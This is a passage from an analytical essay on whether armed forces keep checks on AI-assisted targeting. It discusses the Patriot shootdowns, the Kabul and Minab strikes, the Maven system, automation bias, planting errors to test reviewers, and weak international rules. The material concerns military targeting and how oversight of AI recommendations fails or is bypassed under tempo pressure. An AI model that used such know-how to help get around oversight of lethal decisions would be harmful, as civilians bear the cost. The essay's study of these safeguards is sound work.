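Several of the school's methods kept rank out of the discussion. In an exercise called "5 Will Get You 25", everyone on a staff writes an idea on an unsigned card. The cards change hands five times and each new holder scores the idea from 1 to 5, so the highest possible total is 25. The scorers don't know who wrote each card, so a captain's objection can outscore a colonel's plan. In a premortem, which the school borrowed from the psychologist Gary Klein, the staff imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Both exercises resemble a judgment-first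 design because people write down their views before they hear anyone else's.

The school later also taught students from other services, civilian agencies and allied countries, and the Army put some of its graduates on the staffs of larger headquarters. It closed in 2021, reportedly to save money. No rule required commanders to answer a red team's objections, and a busy staff could see the exercises as time taken from planning. The Army also seems never to have compared plans made with and without the school's graduates, so the school's defenders had little evidence to protect it from cuts.

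### Patriot crews after the shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system can fire automatically or wait for an operator to approve each launch. In Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had held their fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

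Commanders responded within days by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing required an extra step. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how that safeguard failed. When a ballistic missile appeared to be coming in, a crew was ordered to make its launchers ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and hit the F/A-18. The extra step gave people a chance to stop the launch, but they did not know that making the launchers ready would cause the system to fire.

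In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns, thought that control would achieve little without expertise, because a crew that can't tell when the software is wrong will approve whatever it recommends. The controls lasted better than the effort to teach crews when to use them. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley still criticised the Army's training as inadequate.

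### The Kabul strike and the civilian-harm plan

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport, a US strike cell (the team that watches the drone video and directs the strike) followed a white Toyota around the city for eight hours. The cell then directed a strike that killed the driver, an aid worker, and nine others. Seven of the ten were children, as Lawfare notes.

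The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The cell was looking for a white Toyota connected with a bomb plot, and the driver's stops and the containers he loaded seemed to match. Said reported that the video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike cells share information better and check again for children before firing. He also recommended that they include someone whose job is to challenge the prevailing view, and in this case that person would have had most of a day to do so.

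Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, adopted the idea a year later in the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. He ordered new teams to advise commanders on the civilians around a target, procedures for red-teaming targeting decisions to counter confirmation bias, and a centre to study how civilian harm happens. Congress wrote the centre into law that December, and the Pentagon followed with an instruction in 2023.

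Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, dismantled most of it. He cut the civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The programme therefore never had more than about 200 people, in a department of nearly three million. At Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, the team went from ten people to one.

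Reviews by these teams had become routine but were never mandatory, so commanders could stop asking for them without breaking a rule. The legal position is more contested. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes a resolution to impeach Hegseth that Representative Thomas Massie introduced in September 2026. The resolution alleges that Hegseth sought to repeal civilian-protection requirements that Congress had imposed. Even if the law requires a centre to exist, the centre can give a strike cell little help when it has hardly any staff.

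### Collateral damage estimation

Another US check on civilian harm, collateral damage estimation, has lasted much longer. Staff must follow a method set out in a standing instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff since the 2000s. They confirm what the target is and look for civilian buildings that the weapon could damage. If there are any, they check whether a smaller weapon or a different fuse would avoid the harm. If a risk remains, they estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. If the estimate exceeds the limit for the operation, the commander must ask someone more senior to approve the strike.

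The method takes time and trained people, as the civilian-harm teams did, but commanders have their own reasons to want it. They can use the estimate to see whether they have the authority to make the decision, and they can show it to an inquiry afterwards. Staff can also compare the resulting number with a limit, whereas they would have to argue over a dissenter's doubts.

The estimate of civilian harm depends on staff identifying the target correctly. If they mistake a school for a barracks, they will not count the children inside. In *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014), the law professor Gregory McNeal cites US military data from Afghanistan in which mistaken identification accounted for about 70% of the incidents of civilian harm from planned strikes.

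### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total at 175 or more in the first weeks.

The school stood on land that had once been inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. A wall went up between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis described in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The school had a website and was active on social media. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch,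 the Los Angeles Times reports. A US analyst noticed the changes by 2019 and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

According to a legal analysis in Just Security, officers at Centcom reportedly used the outdated entry to produce coordinates for the strike without checking whether it was current. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial images already showed the pitch and painted walls.

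The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site. A review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, but it might not have raised questions.

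Specialists can also compare old and new satellite images of a target. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and without it reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The comparison need not have delayed the war. If it took ten minutes per target, 14 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift. The school was a fixed building that had been on record for years, so analysts could have checked it long before the order to attack.

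### What is not established about Maven's role

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation say some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, and some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reports that former military officials who spoke to Semafor blamed people for putting stale data into Maven.

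Accounts also differ on how the school reached the target list. Bloomberg reports that the site was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, summarising a preliminary Centcom assessment, says the site had been added to an AI-generated list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. The reporting also doesn't show what part, if any, the language model Claude played. Defense One (2026) warns against treating Claude as the system behind Centcom's decisions, since it is one component of Maven.

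If the investigators are right, the staff's mistake was partly one of omission, because they took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. A judgment-first design or a critic probably would not have saved the school if the analyst or the critic had relied on the same database entry. A display showing the date of the last image and the 2019 note would at least have given someone a reason to look again.

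The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, in Newsweek. The investigation was all but complete months ago, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Without the report, the finding of overreliance rests on what unnamed officials have told reporters, and nobody outside can check how the investigators reached it. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release.

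In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and wrote that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Their report concerns the duty to verify and does not establish what Maven did.

### The changes to Maven

On 22 September Bloomberg reported that Centcom had changed how it chooses targets and was using more AI to check intelligence. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of adjustments to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source data on civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

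The open-source data may matter most, because the school's own website was evidence that the database entry was wrong. But Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a false entry will stay there until a person changes it, and anyone who uses it outside Maven will repeat the mistake.

A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new feature had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't tell how well it works without knowing how many targets it examined, how many sound ones it flagged and how many bad ones it missed. No one has said whether an analyst must resolve a flag before the target can go to the next stage. Some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chances of another strike like the one in Minab remain high, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's report.

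The feature could also encourage the expectation that caused trouble before. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated classifications and analysts would find 4 of them unaided. If the software finds 7 and the analysts stop looking, 3 get through instead of 6. But if most of the outdated sites have left no trace in the data Maven can read, the software might find only 2, and 8 would get through if the analysts still stopped looking.

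Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". A force that does not assess the results of its strikes can't know whether its tools have made things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. After Minab they evidently did ask for such features, but no rule requires them to. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that the Pentagon also lacks any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

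### Which checks lasted

The table compares the seven checks on four features and gives their fate.

| Check | Followed a disaster | Required by rule | Slowed the operator | Could stop a decision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's review unit | Yes, the 1973 war | A standing unit, but nobody had to act on its papers | No | No | Still there in 2023 |
| US Army red-team school | Partly, setbacks in Iraq | No | Somewhat, through staff time | No | Closed in 2021 |
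| More operator control of Patriot | Yes, the 2003 shootdowns | Yes, by order | Yes, by seconds | Yes | Controls kept, training fell short |
| Dissenting voice in the strike cell | Yes, Kabul in 2021 | No, a recommendation | Probably | Not specified | Became part of the 2022 plan |
| Civilian-harm teams | Yes, Kabul in 2021 | In part, but reviews of strikes were optional | Somewhat | No, they advised | Cut by about 90% |
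| Collateral damage estimation | No single disaster | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sending it to a senior commander | In use since the 2000s |
| Changes to Maven | Yes, Minab in 2026 | Tighter procedures, details unpublished | Unknown | Unknown | Too early to tell |

These cases are few and not a random sample. Most are well known because something went wrong. Checks that prevented a mistake, or that a unit dropped without publicity, leave much less of a record. The cases also overlap, since the civilian-harm teams grew out of the Kabul review. Budgets and changes of government affected the outcomes too, so the table can be used to suggest explanations but not to test them.

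Disasters seem to help start these checks but do little to sustain them. Nearly all of the checks followed a disaster, including those that later disappeared. The civilian-harm plan began a year after the Kabul strike and lost most of its staff within three years of its launch, after a new secretary with other priorities took over.

Collateral damage estimation delays strikes and has lasted for two decades, while the red-team school, which never held up a strike, has closed, so slowness alone does not explain which checks disappeared. The estimate may have survived because staff can't lawfully skip it and commanders benefit from it. Dropping it would require rewriting the rules for approving strikes, whereas ending the civilian-harm reviews took only staff cuts and a decision not to involve the teams.

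People with the authority to stop a decision did not always make a good one. The Patriot crew could have held fire on 2 April 2003 but did not understand what the system was about to do. A commander can complete a damage estimate without asking whether the building is really a barracks. Israel's intelligence chiefs could likewise read the review unit's papers and carry on as before. The damage estimate and the review unit have lasted partly because people can comply with them without changing their minds.

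## Whether armed forces under time pressure would keep these designs

The changes to Maven are too recent to show whether an armed force would keep an interface that makes people question its recommendations. The case for pessimism has four premises:

1. Armed forces reward commanders for tempo, the rate at which a force decides and acts relative to its opponent.
2. The designs cost tempo, and everyone can see the cost.
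3. Nobody sees the errors that the designs prevent.
4. When a feature has visible costs and unseen benefits, commanders switch it off or staff click through it, unless something enforces its use.

The first and fourth premises are fairly well supported. The second is wrong for much deliberate targeting, and a force could make the third false by testing its reviewers.

### What commanders are rewarded for

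Hegseth put the preference for speed in writing on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy for the whole Pentagon. He told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release, and to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. The strategy also set up a board that can waive internal requirements if no law imposes them. The board could therefore waive a rule that analysts must record a judgment before seeing the software's answer.

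Seven weeks later, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the figure from The Washington Post, which called it "blistering" and partly credited AI. Planners had probably chosen most of those targets beforehand, so the figure is better evidence of how much the force could do in a day than of how fast anyone decided.

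Praise for Maven often takes the same form. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to help 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. A cell of 20 has few people to spare for second opinions.

The US Air Force has also timed software that drafts courses of action, or alternative plans for dealing with a threat. In one 2025 trial, the software took about ten seconds and human crews took about 16 minutes, though a general told reporters that not all of the software's plans would have worked. After a later trial, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human crews' plans. That comparison favors the software because it sets the best program against ordinary crews. Still, the Air Force measured whether the plans would work,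 not only how quickly they were produced.

Deciding quickly also helps more when the opponent could use the extra time to move, hide or shoot. The crew of a mobile launcher could do all three, so speed is worth more against them than against a fixed target such as a barracks.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) argues that armed forces easily favor speed over deliberation when every metric rewards only momentum. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, is describing his own institution. This is his judgment, and he gives no data on promotions. The Pentagon's announcements and metrics support his claim for the United States in 2026, but other armed forces may differ.

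### Where the designs slow a strike

How much tempo a design costs depends on how long the people deciding would otherwise have to wait for something else.

| Kind of decision | Time usually available | What a half-minute check costs | What could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate strike | Hours or days | Staff time, and delay only if reviewers are already fully occupied | All three kinds of design |
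| Dynamic strike | Minutes | Delay, if an aircraft is overhead and waiting | A quick first judgment, or a short evidence display that software prepares while a drone tracks the target |
| Self-defence | Seconds to about a minute | Possibly the lives of the people under attack | Checks made beforehand on how the system is set |

Talbert accepts that safeguards must be relaxed in missile defence or against a drone swarm, where a few seconds can decide who survives. He wants them kept for deliberate and strategic strikes, where a mistake could start a wider war. Even in self-defence, somebody chooses the settings in advance, usually with time to think. Patriot officers, for example, can work out before a shift what the system will do in automatic mode, although the crew can't debate each incoming missile.

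The premise of time pressure therefore holds for some dynamic strikes. It holds so strongly for self-defence that nobody should use these designs at the moment of firing. It is weak for deliberate strikes, although a force can rush those too, as US staff did when they finalised the target list for the first day of the Iran war. If the rules exempt dynamic strikes, commanders who dislike a check could avoid it by calling more strikes dynamic.

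Some of these designs need not delay decisions. A critic model can examine a recommendation waiting in the queue, and airline pilots in an earlier experiment decided faster when software both helped them gather evidence and made recommendations.

Another part of the premise is that the added time is visible, and faster software makes it more so. Suppose a commander takes two minutes to review a plan. If staff spent 16 minutes drafting it, the review takes up 11% of the total time. If software drafted it in ten seconds, the same review takes up 92%. A judgment-first step that adds 14 seconds would lengthen the whole process by 1.3% in the first case and 11% in the second. Anyone looking for delays to remove will now find the check first, because it takes up a larger share of the process even though it takes no longer than before.

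### Planting errors to see who catches them

When a reviewer refuses a wrong recommendation to strike a school, nobody may ever learn what the building was, and the refusal looks the same in the records as one that spared a barracks. The third premise usually holds, but armed forces could change that with seeded tests, in which someone plants wrong recommendations among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch.

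Airports similarly test security screeners with false threats. A screener can look at X-rays for years without seeing a bomb, so neither the screener nor a supervisor knows whether the screener would spot one. Software therefore adds a stored image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener has reacted or let the bag through, the software reveals that the threat was false, records the result and shows the original X-ray.

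In targeting, armed forces would have to plant recommendations they know are right as well as ones they know are wrong. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

The time this takes is small. In the first section's example, 20 reviewers have 240 hours between them for 5,000 targets a day. If 50 of the 5,000 were planted errors, reviewing them would take 2.4 of those hours. After a week, the 350 planted errors would show the team's catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. The force could also compare two interfaces by using a judgment-first design for half of the planted errors. If the design raised the catch rate from 50% to 65%, a week's results would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. (Differences between reviewers would make both estimates somewhat less precise.)

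The catch rate for planted errors also helps to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors, and later checks confirm that 30 of the real recommendations they rejected were wrong. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were 30/0.6 = 50 real errors, and 20 got through. If they catch only 40% of real errors, there were 75, and 45 got through. Real errors may well be harder to spot, because people in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment caught planted errors more often than the AI's own.

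Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors less rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, volunteers searched images resembling X-rayed luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If a targeting system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, planting errors in another 1% would mean reviewers see errors about 11 times as often. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, planting the same number would hardly change how often they see errors. It would still give them feedback, which may have helped Shaw and Nave's participants to resist wrong advice.

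A failed test can also have consequences before anyone is hurt. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency the same day.

The main danger in targeting is that a planted recommendation could lead to a real strike. After a test, an airport only has to show the screener the bag again, but targeting software would have to withdraw the planted recommendation as soon as the reviewer decided, before anyone else could copy it into a report. The false finding about the Chinese ship spread across the US military through such copying. To reduce this risk, a force might run the tests only on deliberate target lists, but it would then learn nothing about how reviewers perform when they are most rushed. No armed force is known to have published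 catch rates from such tests in targeting.

### Switched off or clicked through

The few precedents broadly fit the fourth premise. In the US military, the required estimates of collateral damage outlasted the optional civilian-harm reviews. Israel's review unit lasted without the power to enforce its views, but it did not delay anyone's decisions. This suggests that a voluntary check can last if it burdens operators very little.

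Enforcement can stop a commander from switching a feature off, but it can't make anyone think about the AI's recommendation. Surgical safety checklists may have run into a similar problem. A 2009 study in eight hospitals around the world found that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when surgical teams began using a checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to use one, and they reported almost complete compliance. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths across 101 of those hospitals had gone from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, but some teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

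Talbert expects the same in targeting, with informal workarounds under pressure and compliance so ritualised that it erodes the judgment it was meant to protect. Language models make this easier, since an analyst who has to justify a target in writing can ask a chatbot for the justification. Enforcement therefore needs more than a rule that the feature must stay on. Seeded tests could provide much of what is missing by showing whether people who complete the step catch more errors.

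### The optimists' case

Mistakes also waste a force's own weapons, which gives it a selfish reason to prevent them. A Tomahawk missile costs about $2 million. If 50 of 1,000 targets were wrong and the force fired one missile at each of those 50, it would waste about $100 million and leave the real targets standing.

An opponent can cause such waste on purpose. Talbert describes open-source reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces. The deceived side reportedly lost about half its strength, though he notes that public details are limited. An interface would help against decoys only if the analyst could tell them from real forces, and a quick look at the same image may not be enough for that.

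He also describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras missed a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. A human analyst later recognised him by his uneven walk. A person can thus catch what software misses, but the analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor had suggested that the man was gone. Analysts would probably also need new evidence before they checked a building that a database had mislabelled.

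*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues on grounds of legitimacy that Western armed forces should redesign their oversight, because good oversight is a strategic advantage. Summers accepts that they can't keep its present form at machine speed. In British targeting doctrine, as he explains it, a legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser on whether it should. An AI system's recommendation of a valid target covers at most the legal question. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a peace settlement needs, split a coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence.

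These are good reasons for a government to want the designs, but weaker ones for the commander who has to put up with them. If an ally withdraws its support months later, the government as a whole suffers, and possibly nobody will trace the withdrawal to a rushed approval. Wasted missiles give a commander a more direct reason to care, but only if someone finds out that they hit the wrong target.

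Trained personnel may also be sceptical already, and so more willing to use an interface designed to make them question its recommendations. In the survey by Kahn and colleagues, cadets who worried about the dangers of AI outnumbered those who did not by 36 percentage points, compared with 16 points among the public. The cadets were also more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for AI, so they were not hostile to it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best remedies for automation bias make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Sceptical officers might regard a design that requires this as ordinary good practice.

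But soldiers may lose their scepticism on the job, as the artillery targeter whom Manson described did. Kahn and colleagues themselves give reasons why officers might rely on AI too much, including pressure to decide faster on an automated battlefield. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice came from a test in which they answered before seeing the advice, so that result is a poor argument for leaving the step out.

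### Options that disappear before anyone can choose

Talbert's main objection is that the commander's screen may be the wrong place to intervene. AI-enabled workflows search the imagery, rank what they find and pass on what looks most important, which determines the options a commander can consider. Talbert calls this problem the triage trap, and in it the commander sees one target and can only approve or reject it. He uses "automation bias" for a different case, where a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. Training people to be sceptical won't restore the options that the system filtered out.

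He concludes that the problem is institutional, because doctrine, incentives and senior officers' attitudes determine whether staff see exercising judgment as part of their duty or as a delay. He wants doctrine to specify when a system must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

This is a strong objection to any design that only makes a commander pause, because a commander who records a judgment about the single building on the screen has still not heard about the other buildings. It is weaker against the designs in general, because a force can use them at the step where options are lost. An analyst who writes down what a building might be before seeing the label creates alternatives that the software did not supply. An evidence display that sets "barracks" beside "school" provides the competing hypotheses that Talbert demands.

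Objects that the system ranks too low for anyone to look at are harder to deal with. A force could have people examine a random sample of them. Suppose the system discards 9,900 of 10,000 objects, and 20 of those discarded deserved a look. A reviewer who examines a random 1% of the discarded objects (99) will find, on average, 0.2 of the 20. Sampling on this scale would reveal a system that often discards the wrong objects, but it would rarely recover a particular one.

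Talbert also believes that interfaces matter, and he proposes three safeguards. The person who finds a target should not authorise the strike. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment. Whoever authorises a strike should first explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now. Talbert adds that questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.

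The click rule is sensible and takes little effort. The confidence rule is weaker than a judgment-first design because the analyst still sees the recommendation first and can anchor on it. Talbert thinks the rule would force independent evaluation without slowing operations much, but he gives no measurements. Separating the finder from the approver helps little if the approver receives the finding as an established fact, as the officers planning to board the Chinese ship did.

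The Georgia Tech article supports Talbert's emphasis on institutions. Its author, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies military technology, argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, and that some organisations can make up for a system's weaknesses while others waste its strengths. On that view, an evidence display that protects civilians in one headquarters could go unused in another.

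### What the rules require

None of the main legal and policy texts requires a specific interface. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a set of voluntary commitments. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. At the United Nations, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) set out its provisional text in *Rolling text* (2025) and adopted a final report in September 2026.

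| Text | Legal force | Closest it comes to these designs | Covers software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it | Interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that show the system's status | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration | None | Training people "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" | Yes |
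| UN expert group's draft, December 2025 | Provisional | Measures against automation bias "as much as possible", and understandable interfaces | Generally no |
| UN expert group's report, September 2026 | None | Human judgment and control | Generally no |

The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not prescribe how they exercise that judgment, and a planning tool such as Maven may not count as a weapon.

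The Declaration covers decision-support software and mentions automation bias, but the remedy it proposes is training. In medicine, training has worked less well than steps added at the time of a decision.

"Understandable" is a low standard for an interface, because a screen with a clear recommendation, a fluent paragraph of reasons and a large "accept" button would easily meet it and could increase overreliance. Human approval is also a low standard, and witnesses told Congress on 16 September that it may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

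The UN text became weaker in its last week. The version under discussion still referred to preventing and mitigating bias, and to systems being traceable and explainable, according to a Human Rights Watch statement (2026). Some states, including Russia and the United States, then insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. It does not list bias among the cuts, so some wording on bias may have survived. The loss of traceability matters for evidence displays because they need a record of where each fact came from and when.

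Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the report as non-binding and notes that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations.

The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers any set of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator stepping in. Software that gives a recommendation to a person would seem to fall outside that definition, but the lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that sensors and analytical software could count as parts of an autonomous weapon if they are capable of feeding one. He bases this on a change in wording: earlier drafts referred to "functionally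 integrated" components, while the final one requires only that they operate together. States that are party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, might then have to review the software's legality before using it. The review would assess whether the system can comply with the law, but would not have to consider which screen the analyst sees first.

The experts' report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they work. The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument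 by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier.

The convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement that 163 states want. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on the proposed timetable, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Any international requirement for a particular interface is therefore at least two years away, and it would probably cover decision-support systems only if governments widened the scope of the talks. For now, an armed force that wants these designs will have to require them itself.

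### Conditions that would make survival likelier

Contracts offer the earliest opportunity to secure these designs. Talbert expected purchasing and doctrine decisions made in the 12 to 18 months after January 2026 to determine how people interact with these systems. A contract could require the supplier to hide the recommendation until the analyst records a judgment, show the date of every observation, and keep records that an outside auditor can read. The supplier would then have to build and maintain those features even if a particular commander disliked them. But the board that Hegseth's strategy created could waive such a requirement unless Congress wrote it into law.

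Even if a contract requires a feature, people may not use it. Having it on by default would help. A commander under missile attack must be able to switch it off, but the software could record who did so, when and why, and switch it back on at the end of the shift. This would correct part of the imbalance in the pessimistic argument, because a decision to skip the check would become as visible as the delay the check causes. An auditor outside the unit would have to read the log. If a unit overrode the check 80% of the time, the auditor would have to look at the cases to find out whether the rule was too broad or the commander was avoiding it.

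Limiting the designs to high-stakes strikes would take less time and be easier to justify. Suppose 500 of 5,000 daily recommendations could cause serious civilian harm. At 14 seconds each, requiring a first judgment on only those 500 would take about 2 hours a day, compared with 19 hours for all 5,000. However, a misidentified school may not look like a high-stakes target. Adding a random 2% of the other 4,500 would take another 21 minutes a day. This sample would include few of the individual mistakes, but over several weeks it would show how often the low-stakes label was wrong.

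Seeded tests, which plant errors for reviewers to catch, would give defenders of these designs numbers to cite, which defenders of the US Army's red-team school lacked. For example, a commander who reports processing 5,000 targets could also be required to report that reviewers caught 55% of the planted errors. If a successor removed the design and the figure fell to 40%, the successor would have to explain why.

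Tests with planted errors depend on someone wanting to know the results. The acting head of the airport agency lost his post over a test that injured no one. An officer who remembers that may prefer not to run a test, or may plant errors that are too obvious to miss. Both would be harder if an inspector general chose the planted cases and sent the results to Congress.
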